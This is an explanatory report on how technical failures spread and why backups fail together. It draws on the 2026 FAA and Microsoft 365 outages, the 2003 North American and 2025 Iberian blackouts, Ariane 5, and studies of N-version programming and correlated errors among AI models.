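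CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for the others, because many crashed before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start those computers in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for these files and gave customers some control over when they arrive.

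### Did hurried patches cause other outages that November?

The ground stop came a day after a large Microsoft 365 outage. US banks and the National Security Agency also had outages that week. One explanation was that AI tools had found many security flaws and organisations had broken their own systems by hurrying to patch them.

This is plausible. AI has become much better at finding software flaws, and an organisation that learns of many at once has less time to test each patch. But the official statements are broader. *US intel chief warns of 'bumps in the road' amid tech upgrades* (Betz, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, expected more outages because of ageing infrastructure and "AI-driven upgrades", and that officials had ruled out cyberattacks. *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages as Systems Undergo Upgrades* (Claims Journal, 2026)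 gives the reason as the replacement of ageing systems. Replacing an old computer in order to use AI is different from rushing out a security patch, although a bank might describe either as driven by AI.

The engineer Liz Fong-Jones and the security specialist Bruce Schneier were among those sceptical of the AI explanation. The explanation does not fit the ground stop, where L3Harris was replacing a router, and there is no security patch in any of the competing accounts. Testing it for the other outages requires separate evidence, such as a record of which patch an organisation installed, when, and who or what found the flaw.

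Several outages in one week are also weaker evidence of a common cause than they seem. If large, unrelated outages happen once a week on average, the chance of four or more in a particular week is about 1.9%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 63%. Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, can help show whether a week was unusual, especially when its weekly count is compared with the count for the past 30 days. It cannot show why a service failed, and news coverage of one outage may prompt people to report others.

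The safety researcher David Woods has raised a concern about removing cross-checks, the points at which a second person or a separate program examines the work. This concern applies even if the AI explanation turns out to be wrong. People in a hurry are tempted to cut cross-checks because they seem like a delay and usually find nothing. The harm may come much later, as it did about two years after Britain's flight-planning software lost its check.

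### Patch now or test first?

Delaying a patch can be worse than installing a bad one. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. On 12 May, the WannaCry malware used that flaw to spread around the world, locking people out of their files and demanding payment. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service. Most of the infected NHS computers ran a version of Windows for which the patch was available.

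Rushed patches have also caused failures. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in the design of most computer processors. Intel quickly released fixes, but later that month it advised customers to stop installing some of them because they made computers restart unexpectedly. Microsoft had to pause its own patches for certain machines after the patches left some of them unable to start.

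Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of causing a $5 million outage if a company installs it today, and a week of testing would cut that chance to 0.5%. Testing would then reduce the expected loss from an outage by $75,000. If a break-in would cost $10 million, this rough calculation favors waiting only if the delay raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.75 percentage points.

| | Install today | Test for a week |
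|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an outage | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected cost of a break-in, at a 0.01% chance per day | 0 | $7,000 |
| Expected cost of a break-in, at a 0.5% chance per day | 0 | $350,000 |

Testing is much cheaper at the lower risk of attack, but at the higher risk the company should install the patch at once. The two choices cost the same when the daily chance of a break-in is about 0.11%, or one in 930. Companies seldom know these numbers accurately, but the calculation shows why a single rule for all patches works badly. A computer connected to the internet may need a patch the same day, while a chemical reactor's controller on an isolated network may be safer waiting for the next planned shutdown.

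Publishing a patch also raises the risk of attack for anyone who has not installed it, because attackers can compare the software before and after the patch to work out what the flaw was. AI helps them do this faster. It also helps defenders test patches, but it cannot shorten a test that has to run for a week on real equipment.

Owners who cannot patch safely can instead make the flaw harder to reach, by blocking connections to the vulnerable machine or switching off the feature that contains the flaw. The FAA, for example, disabled broadcasting on its routers while L3Harris waited for new software. The owner loses whatever the connection or feature provided, and these temporary measures tend to stay in place long after people have forgotten the reason for them.

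### What staged rollouts can and cannot catch

A staged rollout works best against faults that appear quickly and on most machines. If a fault affects a proportion *p* of machines, the chance of seeing it at least once among the first *n* is:

- Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault in an update affects one machine in 1,000, engineers who install the update on 100 machines first have only a 9.5% chance of seeing the fault. They would need about 3,000 machines for a 95% chance. The machines also have to be typical of those that will get the update later. Engineers who test only on new computers in the company's own offices will learn little about how the update will affect a 20-year-old server in a warehouse.

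Each stage of a rollout has to last long enough for a fault to appear, but in a security emergency, machines in later stages remain vulnerable while they wait. With four stages a day apart, the last group is exposed for three extra days. Even that delay would have been too short to catch the fault in the 2021 flight-planning software.

L3Harris had been converting the FAA's sites one at a time and had finished more than 70% of the planned work, largely without interrupting service. Yet a router at a single remote site, El Dorado, helped bring down most of the network. When Falcon crashed one computer, the computer next to it kept running, but the El Dorado router could flood equipment hundreds of miles away. A staged rollout limits damage only if the first machines cannot harm the rest, so the old equipment needed its own protection, such as a limit on how many messages it would accept from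 any one site.

Engineers also have to notice when an early stage goes wrong. The failed installation on 21 October was a warning about El Dorado. The router in Texas had been in place for a few weeks when it also malfunctioned, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). If it began malfunctioning before 13 November, better monitoring could have revealed the problem in time.

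### Rollbacks and change freezes

Rollback means returning to the previous version when a change goes wrong. Many cloud companies use software that restores the old version automatically if errors rise above a set limit after a release. This can shorten an outage from hours to minutes. The company must keep the old version ready to run, sometimes on a second set of servers. If the limit is too low, the software will also reverse good releases because of unrelated errors.

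Some changes are difficult to reverse. Once a new program has converted a database to a new format, the old program may not be able to read it. A technician who has removed a router and its copper line cannot restore them with a command. Rollback can also make the problem worse if people have misunderstood the fault. During Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty trading, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then started running the abandoned function too, and the losses grew faster.

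A change freeze is a set period in which an organisation allows only urgent changes. Shops often impose one before Christmas, and banks at the end of the financial year. A freeze makes an outage less likely when it would cost the most, but the postponed changes pile up. If engineers then install 50 changes together, there are 1,225 pairs that might interact, and when something breaks, they have 50 possible causes to check instead of one.

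Google uses a more flexible rule, which lets programmers keep releasing new features as long as the service stays within its downtime allowance. A service with a target availability of 99.9%, for example, may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up that allowance, the programmers release only urgent corrections and security patches until it is reliable again. This suits a website that can tolerate a few short failures better than it suits air traffic control.

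The FAA also imposed a narrow freeze. On 17 November it confirmed that it had stopped installing Juniper routers, according to *FAA Stops Installation of HPE Juniper Routers In Wake Of Ground Stop* (Burke and Narcisi, 2026). Duffy called the pause "prudent", which is fair while nobody knows exactly why the router at El Dorado flooded the network. But during the pause, the sites waiting for a new router will depend on the old devices that could not cope with the flood.

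## How a small fault spreads through a whole network

The router at El Dorado set off a flood because devices kept copying its messages to one another. More often, trouble spreads because working equipment takes on the load of failed equipment. This can cause a cascade, a chain of failures in which each one adds load or errors that cause the next. Each automatic response may be sensible. A website that loses a server should send its visitors to the others, and when a power line disconnects, its current shifts at once to the remaining lines. But the remaining equipment may not have enough spare capacity for the extra load.

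### How much the survivors have to carry

Suppose identical servers share their work equally. If a fraction *f* of them fails and the rest take over everything, the load on each survivor is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *f*):

| Share of servers lost | Load on each survivor, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 14% | 1.16 times |
| 33% | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |

Whether the remaining servers can handle the extra load after a failure depends on how busy they already were. If ten servers are each running at 85% of capacity and one fails, the other nine run at about 94%, and customers notice nothing. If a second fails, the remaining eight would have to run at 106%. They slow down or stop, and the whole group soon fails, although only two servers were faulty.

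### Why most cascades stop early

In a real network the load does not spread evenly, and a failure may overload one neighbour, several or none. A branching model, of the kind that epidemiologists use for infections, deals with this by working with averages. Let *r* be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure then causes *r* more, those cause *r*², and so on:

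- Expected total = 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*), for *r* below 1

| *r* | Expected total, including the first failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Operators would find it hard to notice the difference between the last two rows. If the further failures follow the usual statistical pattern for rare, independent events, about 41% of cascades stop at the first failure when *r* is 0.9, and about 37% do when *r* is 0.99. Most days look much the same in both cases, and the higher average comes from a few very large cascades. Once *r* reaches 1, the sum has no finite value. A cascade may then continue until it runs out of parts to break, but it can also end by chance, as about 42% of cascades do when *r* is 1.5.

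The model's main weakness is that it treats *r* as constant. In 2012, the engineer Ian Dobson used a US utility's records of power line outages to show that each outage tended to cause more outages as a cascade went on. This makes sense, because the surviving lines are carrying more power by then. The model is better for comparing the risk of two operating conditions than for predicting a particular blackout.

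### Microsoft 365, November 2026: a defect that needed a busy day

On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, stopped working for most of its users. Connections to it pass through gateway servers, and in July Microsoft had changed the Windows software on those servers to correct an earlier problem. The change contained a latent fault involving locks, which let only one process at a time use a shared resource. Under heavy load, so many processes competed for the same locks that they used up the server's processor time and memory. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker hardware with fewer cores.

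Microsoft (2026) said in its final report that three conditions together triggered the fault: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. It maintained that this combination would have been within normal limits without the defect. In its preliminary report, Microsoft had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the total, to an unrelated problem the day before. Whatever the cause, the remaining servers had about 16% more to carry before the Teams traffic arrived.

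That traffic arrived about 15 hours before the outage, in an automatic transfer between two gateway systems. Isolated servers soon began to fail in some regions, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The main sequence followed, in UTC:

1. At 16:20 on 12 November, engineers received an alert about Exchange Online. Servers were locking up, and the traffic management system was redirecting their users to healthy servers, which then locked up too.
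2. In under two hours more than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding. If all the traffic had reached the remaining fifth, each of them would have had five times its usual load.
3. By 19:20 engineers had established that demand had not risen overall. The extra load came from the missing servers.
4. At 07:20 the next morning, after restarts and other measures had failed, they began installing an update that restored the old code.
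5. They returned servers to service in batches, beginning with Asia Pacific and then Europe. Webmail was back to normal worldwide at 14:17, and the outage ended at 16:10.

The three hours before step 3 are understandable, because a server that receives a failed neighbour's traffic cannot distinguish it from new demand. The spread between regions is harder to excuse, because Microsoft had divided its equipment into separate "capacity units" to contain such a failure. The preliminary report attributed the failure of these divisions to "a separate issue". Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that Exchange Online could not switch to another gateway "for scale reasons", whereas most Teams chats and meetings kept working.

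Redmond (2026) reports in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, although not every customer lost service for all of it. A service with a 99.9% availability target is allowed that much downtime over 33 months. The outage fits poorly with the theory that hurried patches broke services that week, since Microsoft had rolled out the July update over several weeks and then run it for more than three months.

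### Failures that outlast their trigger

Microsoft's engineers restarted many servers early on, but waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. A metastable failure continues after its trigger has gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) gives the retry storm as the standard example. A program sends its request again if it receives no answer within a set time, called the timeout. This helps when a message has been lost, but when the server is merely slow, the repeated request adds to its load.

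*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives a numerical example of the process. A server can answer 300 requests a second, and users send 280. A brief disturbance delays the answers beyond the timeout, so the users' software sends every request twice and the load rises to 560. After the disturbance ends, users still make only 280 new requests a second, but retries keep the load at 560. The server can't keep up, so its answers stay late and the software keeps retrying.

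To break the loop, engineers have to bring the total below 300 requests a second. While every request comes twice, they can admit fewer than 150 new ones a second and must turn away nearly half the users. Once answers are prompt again, the retries stop and everyone can return. The problem is worse when several programs stand between the user and the data. If three programs in a row each try a failed call three times, one request can become 27.

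In 2022, Lexiang Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. According to the summary of their results in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, retries sustained more than half of the failures, and at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. Companies choose which failures to describe in public, so these counts are weak evidence of how common metastable failures are overall.

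Retries are only one kind of loop that can keep a failure going. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) sets out four classes, based on whether the initial shock adds work or reduces capacity, and whether the loop that follows adds work or reduces capacity. In the AWS outage of October 2025, the shock was a loss of capacity, and the loop was the repeated attempts to renew server leases. Microsoft's outage is a less clear example because the July defect was still in the servers, so engineers had to remove it as well as limit traffic.

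### North America, 2003: an hour without alarms

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in the territory of FirstEnergy, a power company serving the area around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio. At 14:14 the alarm software in its control room stopped working because of a race condition, the same type of fault as at AWS. The operators could not see from their screens that the software had failed, and they took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was healthy.

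A power line heats up as it carries more current, and the metal expands and sags. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath its lines, and within 36 minutes three major lines touched them and disconnected:

| Time | Line | Load when it failed, as a share of its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

None of the three lines had exceeded its limit. Each loss pushed more current onto the others, but they could have carried the increase if they had not touched trees. Smaller lines nearby then began to fail. At 16:05:57 a fourth large line, Sammis–Star, disconnected without touching anything, because its protective relay had registered the heavy current and low voltage as a short circuit. The cascade then moved too fast for people to intervene, and by 16:12 the north-eastern grid had broken into pieces.

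The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimated that the blackout affected 61,800 megawatts of demand and cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Some American customers waited four days for power. Parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

OGJ's *Task force* (2004) summarised the official causes as operator error, line maintenance issues and a lack of reactive power. "Operator error" is an incomplete description, because the operators' alarms had failed without warning. But they had an hour between the first major line failure and that of Sammis–Star, and they were slow to believe callers from other companies who reported signs of trouble. The regional coordinator that should have warned them also lacked a current picture of the grid, partly because an analyst had forgotten to switch an automatic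 program back on. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force grouped the causes more broadly as poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition, inadequate tree trimming and inadequate diagnostic support from the coordinators. It wanted compulsory reliability rules with substantial penalties, and the US Congress passed a law to that effect in 2005.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: a cascade of rising voltage

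The lines in Ohio failed as they carried more current and the voltage fell. In Spain the lines carried less current, the voltage rose, and generators disconnected to protect themselves. The reason lies in how a long line handles reactive power. In simplified form:

- Reactive power supplied by a line = *V*²*B* − *I*²*X*

Here *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current, and *B* and *X* are constants that depend on the line. Suppose the first term is 60 megavars (a unit of reactive power) and the second is 90 at full current. The line absorbs a net 30 megavars, which holds the voltage down. If the current halves, the second term falls to a quarter of its value, or 22.5, and the line supplies 37.5 megavars. That raises the voltage, which increases the first term.

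The Spanish grid was already close to trouble that morning. Power flows had been swinging back and forth, and French and Spanish operators took agreed measures to calm them. The measures worked, but they also lightened the load on the lines and so raised the voltage. During the swings, spells of low voltage had required operators to disconnect shunt reactors, and some were still disconnected when the voltage rose. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, against 420 in Portugal, which left little room below the level at which generators disconnect. ENTSO-E identifies three large losses of output:

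| Time | Place | Output lost (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 |
| 12:33:17 | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 |

The total is 2,010 megawatts, or about 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain lost, according to the industry website Digital Substation. Continental Europe keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, so it should have been able to manage a simple shortage of this size. But the generators that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, and without their output some lines carried less power. Both effects raised the voltage at the remaining generators. Small solar installations, including some on household roofs, also disconnected.

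By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were falling out of step with the rest of Europe and their frequency was dropping. When the automatic defence plans cut off customers, the lines carried even less current, and those customers' equipment stopped absorbing whatever reactive power it had been taking from the grid.

Renewable energy did not cause the blackout by itself. Wind and solar plants accounted for most of the early losses, but some conventional plants also did too little to control voltage. Modern wind and solar plants can control voltage if the rules and their settings require it. ENTSO-E (2026) describes its proposed remedies as "already technologically deployable". In June 2025 Spain's regulator approved new rules allowing renewable plants to help control voltage.

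### Cutting demand and cutting connections

Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest. In continental Europe, relays start doing this automatically if the frequency falls to 49 cycles per second, and disconnect more customers in steps if it keeps falling. The 2003 inquiry concluded that shedding about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, 2.4% of the demand eventually affected, could have prevented the wider blackout if it had been done before Sammis–Star failed. An operator who gives such an order has to black out thousands of homes to avert something that may not happen, and FirstEnergy's operators did not know their system was in danger. For a fast rise in voltage, the grid needs equipment that absorbs more reactive power within seconds, and ENTSO-E wants defence plans to cover such events.

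A server can shed load by quickly rejecting requests it has no time to answer. Programmers can also limit the number of requests that reach it. One method copies the electrical circuit breaker. After a set number of failed calls, a program stops calling the service, waits, and sends a single test request before resuming. Programmers can also cap retries, often at 10% of ordinary requests. In the example above, a 10% cap would hold the load to 308 requests a second instead of 560, still slightly more than the server's limit of 300. A 5% cap would give 294, so the right cap depends on how much spare capacity the server has.

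Breakers that protect lines and generators can do harm if they trip too readily. The relay on Sammis–Star disconnected a line that had no short circuit, and many Spanish generators had protection settings that did not suit the grid. An owner has good reason to protect an expensive generator, but if hundreds of owners choose cautious settings, a moderate disturbance can disconnect many generators within seconds. A grid operator therefore needs some say over the settings on equipment it does not own.

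Islanding limits a cascade by splitting the network into parts that can run separately. In 2003 most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces separated from the collapsing grid and kept their power, because generation and demand there were roughly in balance. An island with 3,000 megawatts of generation and 4,000 of demand has to shed a quarter of its load within seconds or it will fail too. In April 2025 the links between Spain and France disconnected, which left Iberia without outside help, but ENTSO-E found no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe. Cloud companies build similar divisions between groups of servers. Microsoft's divisions failed when it needed them, so companies have to test theirs under realistic conditions.

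### Restarting after a total shutdown

Most large power stations need electricity to start, for pumps, fans and control equipment. After a total blackout, operators either begin with stations that can start by themselves, such as hydroelectric plants with batteries or diesel generators, or draw power from a neighbouring country. They then energise a line to the next station, use it to start that station, and connect customers in small blocks to keep generation and demand balanced. An energised line with almost no load raises the voltage, so the recovery partly recreates the conditions behind the Iberian blackout.

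Spain and Portugal restored power using hydroelectric plants and, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), the links with France and Morocco. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. ENTSO-E made recommendations on testing power stations meant to start without outside power and on communications during a blackout, because the people restoring the grid have to talk to one another while ordinary networks may be down.

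Restoring service to everyone at once is risky because customers' equipment can overload the system. When power returns after hours without it, refrigerators and heaters all switch on together, so a district can draw far more than usual. Waiting email programs can likewise flood a restarted server with requests. Microsoft returned its gateways in batches for this reason, and after a separate outage of its Azure cloud service in October 2025 it made recovery "gradual by design", according to *RESOLVED* (2025), a Boston University notice to its users. A gradual recovery keeps some customers waiting longer but reduces the risk of a second collapse.

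### What spare capacity costs

A company that wants to survive the loss of one site at its busiest hour needs enough equipment at the others to carry everything. With *n* equal sites, it has to buy *n* ÷ (*n* − 1) times the capacity that peak demand requires:

| Number of sites | Extra capacity needed | Extra cost if the basic equipment costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | $100 million |
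| 3 | 50% | $50 million |
| 5 | 25% | $25 million |
| 10 | 11% | $11 million |

Using more, smaller sites makes it cheaper to keep enough spare capacity to survive losing one, but it also adds connections through which a fault can spread. Surviving the loss of 80% of the servers would take five times the normal capacity. Almost nobody will pay for that, so containing a cascade early is the only affordable protection against a loss on that scale.

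Grid operators follow a similar rule, known as N−1, which requires that the loss of any one line or generator not overload the rest. To meet it, they run some lines below full capacity and sometimes use an expensive power station when a cheaper one is available elsewhere. After a loss, North American operators had 30 minutes to get the network back to a state where it could withstand another. In Ohio the second major line failed 26 minutes after the first, and the operators had not begun to respond because they did not know that the first had failed.

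A network can also have less spare capacity than its operators think. Microsoft said its gateways should have coped with the maintenance, the Teams traffic and the peak in demand together. But the defect had lowered the load at which a server stopped responding, so the gateways had had less spare capacity since July. Microsoft could have discovered this by loading its newest machines with realistic traffic until they failed.

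## Why backup systems fail together

A backup often fails for the same reason as the main equipment. Britain's backup flight-plan computer ran the same software as the main one, so the same flight plan stopped both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. Because of such failures, redundancy (spare equipment or a second method that takes over when the first fails) usually improves reliability much less than multiplying the parts' failure probabilities would suggest.

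### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose a pump fails to start once in every 1,000 attempts, and a plant installs a second pump of the same type. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as contaminated oil or a wrong setting on both:

- Both fail from the shared cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
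- Both fail from separate causes: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009
- Total: about 0.000051, or once in roughly 20,000 attempts

The pair of pumps fails about fifty times as often as it would if their failures were independent. This calculation uses the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. The model originated in the nuclear industry in 1974 and is still the most widely used of its kind, according to *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026).

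| Beta | Two pumps both fail once in | Three pumps all fail once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 attempts | 1,000,000,000 attempts |
| 1% | 91,000 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 19,600 | 20,000 |
| 10% | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 20% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Once beta is above zero, a third identical pump adds almost nothing to reliability. In the model, a shared cause always disables every unit, but in practice one sometimes survives, so the real benefit of a third pump is slightly larger. Even so, cutting beta from 5% to 1% improves reliability far more than adding another pump.

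### Where the values of beta come from

Records of common-cause failures are scarce, so most engineers estimate beta with a checklist. The best-known checklist is in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment. Its 37 questions cover matters such as physical separation, staff training and protection from heat and damp. The total score gives a beta of 0.5% to 5% for control computers and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves.

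Field records suggest that these values can be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed betas of 11% to 20% for equipment where the industry's handbook had given 5% to 7%. For emergency shutdown valves, the beta rose from 5% to 12%, so a pair of them would fail together more than twice as often as designers had assumed.

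The result depends on how one counts shared failures. In the study, 54 level sensors had failed dangerously. Thirteen of them failed in three shared events, which disabled nine, two and two sensors. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta of 24%. Treating each event as the loss of two sensors gives 6 ÷ 47, or 13%. The team also counted failures as shared even when the devices belonged to different safety systems, which raises the figures.

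Govardhan Rao argues the opposite, that the checklist often sets beta too high and so leads companies to add unnecessary equipment. Her railway data also suggested that shared failures come mainly from operating practices, while the checklist concentrates on design. Both criticisms can be right, because the same checklist is used for equipment as different as an oil valve full of sand and a railway signal.

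Nuclear operators have some of the best records of common-cause failures. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that common-cause events at US plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good news for safety, but with fewer events to count, the remaining risk is harder to estimate.

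A common-cause failure needs a root cause and something that exposes several components to it. Hauge and colleagues give the example of sand flowing through a pipe with two similar valves. A filter removes the root cause, while moving one valve to another pipe, or using a different type, makes the valves less likely to fail together. Technicians who maintain many types of device know each one less well, but the benefit of using different types can be large. When the 2011 tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, only one of its 13 emergency diesel generators kept supplying power. It was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground, and it helped save two of the six reactors.

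### Ariane 5: a backup with the same software

A second computer protects against a broken chip. It gives almost no protection against a software fault if both computers run the same program on the same data. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, for this reason. It carried two identical inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. One guided the rocket and the other stood by. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives this sequence:

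1. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the standby unit tried to store a number related to horizontal speed in a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number was too large, and the unit shut itself down.
2. Some 0.05 seconds later the active unit did the same.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
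4. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

The software came from Ariane 4, where the number had never grown so large. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. The routine that failed did nothing useful after lift-off. Engineers had left it running on earlier rockets so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Programmers had identified seven numbers that might overflow and protected four of them. They believed the other three could not get too big, so they left them unprotected to limit the computer's workload.

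The specification required a unit to shut down whenever it detected such an error. That makes sense if the likely cause is a random hardware fault and a working spare is available, but here the rule shut down two units with working hardware. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate after an error. It also wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until they have shown otherwise, because it had found that the Ariane programme assumed the opposite.

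### The Knight and Leveson experiment

An obvious remedy is to have different people write the backup's software. In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. The method works well if the programs fail independently.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those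 of a carefully checked reference program.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But their failures clustered:

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs expected if failures were independent | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | About 126 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | Fewer than 1 | 704 |

Eight programs failed at once on each of two inputs. Some students had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Neither error came from the specification. About half of all the faults involved at least two programs, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

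Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, partly because it used students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that critics had misdescribed their work. The original paper covered only one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and concluded that the method may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that it is useless.

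### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

A theory published by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee in 1985 explains the clustering. Its main idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* summarises it, is that some of the demands on a program are harder than others. Call an input's difficulty the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Then, for two programs:

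- Chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any realistic case the programs fail together more often than that. Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure and each program has a one-in-ten chance of failing on the remaining 1%. A single program then fails once in 1,000 inputs, the same rate as the pump. Even if the programmers never met, two programs fail together once in 10,000 inputs, a hundred times as often as independence would imply.

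In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to teams that use different methods. If programs written with one method tend to fail on inputs that programs written with the other handle well, the two can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* describes a small example from a reactor-protection experiment, in which one program's wrong answers were always 1 and the other's were always 0, so both could never be wrong on the same input.

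### The case for diverse designs

Bishop also suspects that the anti-missile problem was close to a worst case. Its logic repeatedly tests whether any of several conditions is true. A true condition hides an error in the others, so the errors in different programs tend to show up at the same moments. By his analysis, this effect alone could multiply shared failures by ten or a hundred.

Other experiments found that using several versions of a program reduced failures, but by varying amounts. In a NASA study with 20 programs, an average group of three failed about a quarter as often as a single program. In a later flight-control study, with tighter management and a better specification, the average group failed about one-thirteenth as often. Using several versions helps most when each is already good. If each program has a 50% chance of being fault-free, the chance that a voting group of three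 has a fault-free majority is also 50%. If each has a 90% chance, the group's chance is 97%.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that design diversity clearly improves reliability, but that experts disagree about how much and find it very hard to measure for a particular system. The usual target for an airliner's flight controls is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or 114,000 years, which is too long to test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments therefore cannot justify assuming that software versions fail independently at this level of reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak.

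Separate teams working from the same specification also share its errors. On Ariane 5, the specification omitted the new rocket's trajectory and required a shutdown after any error, so a second team might well have produced the same failure. Bishop recommends applying diversity to the whole system where possible. For example, one safety system might drop control rods into a reactor when the temperature rises, while another injects boron when the pressure rises. Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so the computers' outputs don't have to match. Where a system has a safe state, a difference between two programs' results can be used to trigger it. Sweden's railways ran two programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the results differed.

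### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

N-version programming used to cost roughly *N* times as much as writing one program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are trying the method again because language models have made code so cheap. Companies can also ask several models the same question, or have one model check another's work. Whether this helps depends on how much the models' errors overlap.

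*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was higher for models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so better models may be converging on the same mistakes. Some of this overlap may be less worrying, because some wrong answers are nearly right and good models are more likely to choose them.

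*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote. Weaker models will have lowered the vote's accuracy, but that is not enough to explain the result, because 15 independent models that were each right only 75% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

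Forecasting gives similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. For forecasters with errors of similar size, this makes a large difference to the value of averaging three opinions:

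| Correlation between errors | Reduction in typical error from averaging three forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.77 | 8% |

GPT-4o is an old model, but the Colombian results are from October 2026. If overlap grows with accuracy, newer models will not necessarily be more independent.

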